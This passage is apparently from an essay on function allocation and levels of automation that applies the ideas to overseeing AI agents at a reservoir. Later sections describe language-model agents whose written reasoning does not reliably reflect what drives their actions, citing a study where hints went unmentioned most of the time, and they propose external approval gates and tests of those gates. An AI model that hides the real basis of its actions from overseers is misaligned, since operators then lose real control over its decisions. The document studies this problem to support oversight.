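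This reply works well for someone investigating a decision afterwards. An investigator can ask what the officer noticed and what else he could have done, even if the officer never asked himself these questions. Klein's team asked such questions, although the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives.

It is a weaker defence of dividing the work, because a designer who gives one stage to a machine needs something that can pass between the stages, such as a menu or a probability. Nothing like that existed in the burning house. If a machine had done the sensing and reported only the temperature, the officer would have lost the contrast between the heat and the quiet, which may have prompted the order to leave. The objection has less force for a hiring committee or a town council, where people already pass written lists and forecasts to one another.

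### Planning how people and machines depend on each other

Engineers can divide work into stages even if people do not naturally work that way, so critics of function allocation have also asked whether the resulting systems work well. The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan argued in *Allocation of Functions Between Man and Machines in Automated Systems* (1963) that comparing people with machines task by task is a mistake. To make the comparison, an engineer has to describe the person's work in the terms used for a machine. Once the engineer can do that, he can usually build a machine to do the work, so the person loses the comparison. Jordan thought people and machines were complementary, each lacking the other's strength, and that designers should ask how to combine the flexibility of people with the consistency of machines.

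Sidney Dekker and David Woods added in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002; MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at") that giving a task to a machine changes the work left for people. For example, the list of aircraft in Kaber's radar experiment gave the students something new to read. A designer who just subtracts the machine's tasks from the person's will miss this new work and any loss of skill or awareness.

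Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, applied these criticisms to levels of automation. A machine's level depends on how broadly its task is defined. Some cars in the Urban Challenge, a US defence agency's contest for driverless vehicles, could follow a road but not deal with traffic. They were only partly autonomous on the contest's course, but would have been fully autonomous if the task had been only to follow an empty road. Sheridan and Verplank had limited their table to "a single elemental decisive step", a restriction that later writers forgot.

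Johnson and colleagues also question the order of the levels, which treats fetching options as a smaller role than selecting one. If the machine can filter the options and the person has no other way to find them, the machine may have more power than its level suggests, as with the ranking in the hiring example.

Their alternative is to plan interdependence, by listing what each side needs from the other. The table adapts their example to the reservoir:

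| Activity | Who does it | What that party needs from the other |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for options | operator | whether the program is working |
| List the possible releases | program | a request, and news such as a gate under repair |
| Select a release | program | the operator's preferences |
| Approve it | operator | the reasons for it and how confident the program is |
| Open the gates | program | approval, and any limits on the release |
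| Report back | program | which events the operator wants to hear about |

Some of these needs must be met, such as approval, without which the gates stay shut. Others only help, such as a message that the storm is running late. If the designer lets the program go straight from listing releases to selecting one, a scale of levels shows only that automation has increased. The table shows that the operator can no longer see the options or influence the selection.

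But the designer must divide the work into activities before drawing up such a table, and several of these activities closely resemble stages. Interdependence analysis therefore adds to function allocation more than it replaces it. The 2011 article also includes no test of whether designers who use the method build better systems.

The computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that levels of automation wrongly imply that more automation must mean less human control. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated yet gives the surgeon finer control over an incision. He thinks Parasuraman's separate stages still encourage designers to aim for full automation. He also objects to treating computers as teammates, as Johnson and Bradshaw do, because he wants responsibility to stay clearly with people.

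### In defence of lists and levels

Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou defended the Fitts list, the oldest of these schemes, in *Why the Fitts List Has Persisted Throughout the History of Function Allocation* (2014). They judged it as a scientific theory and found it plausible, simple and general. They think it captures the main pattern in automation, that machines take over the tasks they do better. Their argument supports the list well as a summary of history, but the list is less useful as advice because a system can be worse even when each task goes to whoever does it better. Kaliardos and Hansman note that Fitts himself recognised this.

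Christopher Wickens, who helped devise the model with four separate functions, defended it in 2018 as a source of testable predictions. One is that people recover less well from a breakdown when the machine was also choosing for them. The evidence for that prediction is limited in places, but experimenters could not have looked for the effect without separating analysis from choice.

David Kaber was more willing to concede faults. EE World's *researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists criticisms he discussed, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for the result. He still found the levels useful as descriptions, and thought that better data on human performance could turn them into predictive models. Jamieson and Skraaning were sceptical. Fitts and colleagues had recognised the need for such data in 1951, and in 1985 Harold Price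 was still complaining that allocation methods needed large amounts of it, calibrated to each new design.

Neither defence shows that a designer can stop after assigning the stages. Four stages can be assigned to two parties in 16 ways, none of which specifies what information the operator and the program should exchange. An assignment is still a quick way to compare two designs, and it can show that a machine determines which options the operator chooses from.

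### AI agents without internal boundaries

Both sides of that dispute assume that a designer knows which part of the machine does what, but after end-to-end training the designer may not know. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), engineers at the chip company Nvidia trained a neural network to turn images from a car's front camera directly into steering commands, using the steering of human drivers as the target. They did not require it to list possible manoeuvres or predict their results. It may have calculated something similar, but a person who wanted to take over the predicting would have had no obvious place to insert a forecast.

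Engineers can instead build a driving program from separate parts that detect other vehicles, predict where they will go and plan a path. Another program, or in principle a person, can then make the predictions while the other parts stay the same.

An agent built on a language model falls between these designs. It often writes down options, forecasts and reasons before it acts, as if deciding in stages, but this text may not determine the action. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time. Newer models may do better. Even so, someone who corrects an agent's written forecast cannot assume that the agent will act on the correction.

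### Imposing a boundary from outside

A designer can still build a boundary around such a system. At the reservoir, this would take several measures together:

- The agent has to stop and hand over a product that the operator can read and change, such as a menu with an estimated cost for each release.
- A separate program holds the password for the gates and opens them only after the operator has approved a release.
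- The next stage uses only the approved product. For instance, a different program could rank the releases without seeing the agent's earlier notes, so a preference in those notes could not influence it directly.

The third measure protects only partly, because the agent's preference can also affect which options it puts on the menu. If the agent leaves out the partial release, the ranking program will not add it back. The operator therefore needs a second source of options or permission to add his own.

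A tester can check whether the boundary between two stages works by changing what one stage passes to the next. At the reservoir, the tester replaces the forecast of 0.3 with 0.1 and keeps the costs the same. The recommendation should change from a partial release to holding the water. If it doesn't, the system is using some other forecast or some other rule, and an operator who edits the displayed forecast has less control over the recommendation than he thinks.

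Boundaries between stages also create problems. Information that doesn't fit into the handover is lost, as when nine ratings record only part of what a biopsy slide shows. Checking every step is slow, but if a person checks only the large ones, a series of small gate openings could add up to a full release that nobody approved. The designer therefore has to decide what counts as one decision before dividing it. Johnson and colleagues found the same difficulty with levels.

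### Which parts can become rules

Kaliardos and Hansman take an intermediate position. They ask which parts of a decision people understand well enough to write down as exact rules. They call a process structured if it could be an ordinary computer program, and unstructured if it could not. They believe many decisions are semi-structured, with parts of both kinds. In a cockpit, the autopilot follows fixed rules to hold a course, while the pilot sets the course using experience, instructions and the sound of the engines.

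Applied to the reservoir, this distinction runs through the stages and not between them:

| Stage | Structured part | Unstructured part |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | compare the water level with a threshold | notice that something about the dam looks odd |
| Proposing | list every permitted gate setting | think of asking a neighbouring dam to hold back water |
| Predicting | calculate the flow through an open gate | judge whether the farmers will heed a warning |
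| Choosing | add up the expected costs | decide how much a flooded farm matters |

It may therefore be better to hand over part of a stage than the whole. The operator could let a program list the gate settings and still think up other responses himself. A designer who leaves part of a decision unstructured postpones that part until the system is in use. He gives up some control over the outcome but gains flexibility when something unforeseen happens.

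Kaliardos and Hansman recognised that people can do structured work, such as following a pilot's checklist, and that machines can do unstructured work, as trained neural networks do. In 1999 they still took a lack of structure as a reason to favour a person, because automated unstructured processes were not yet common. Language models now do much work that nobody can reduce to rules, so whether a task is structured no longer settles whether a person or a machine should do it.

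Distinguishing rules from unstructured processes helps a designer decide how to check the work. An engineer can read a rule before anyone uses it, but can test an unstructured process only on examples, whether a person or a neural network carries it out. As people learn, they can also turn some unstructured judgments into rules. A council that has compared many flood plans may be able to write down what a farm is worth to it and let a program apply the figure. It would still have no figure for a cemetery if the next plan would flood one.
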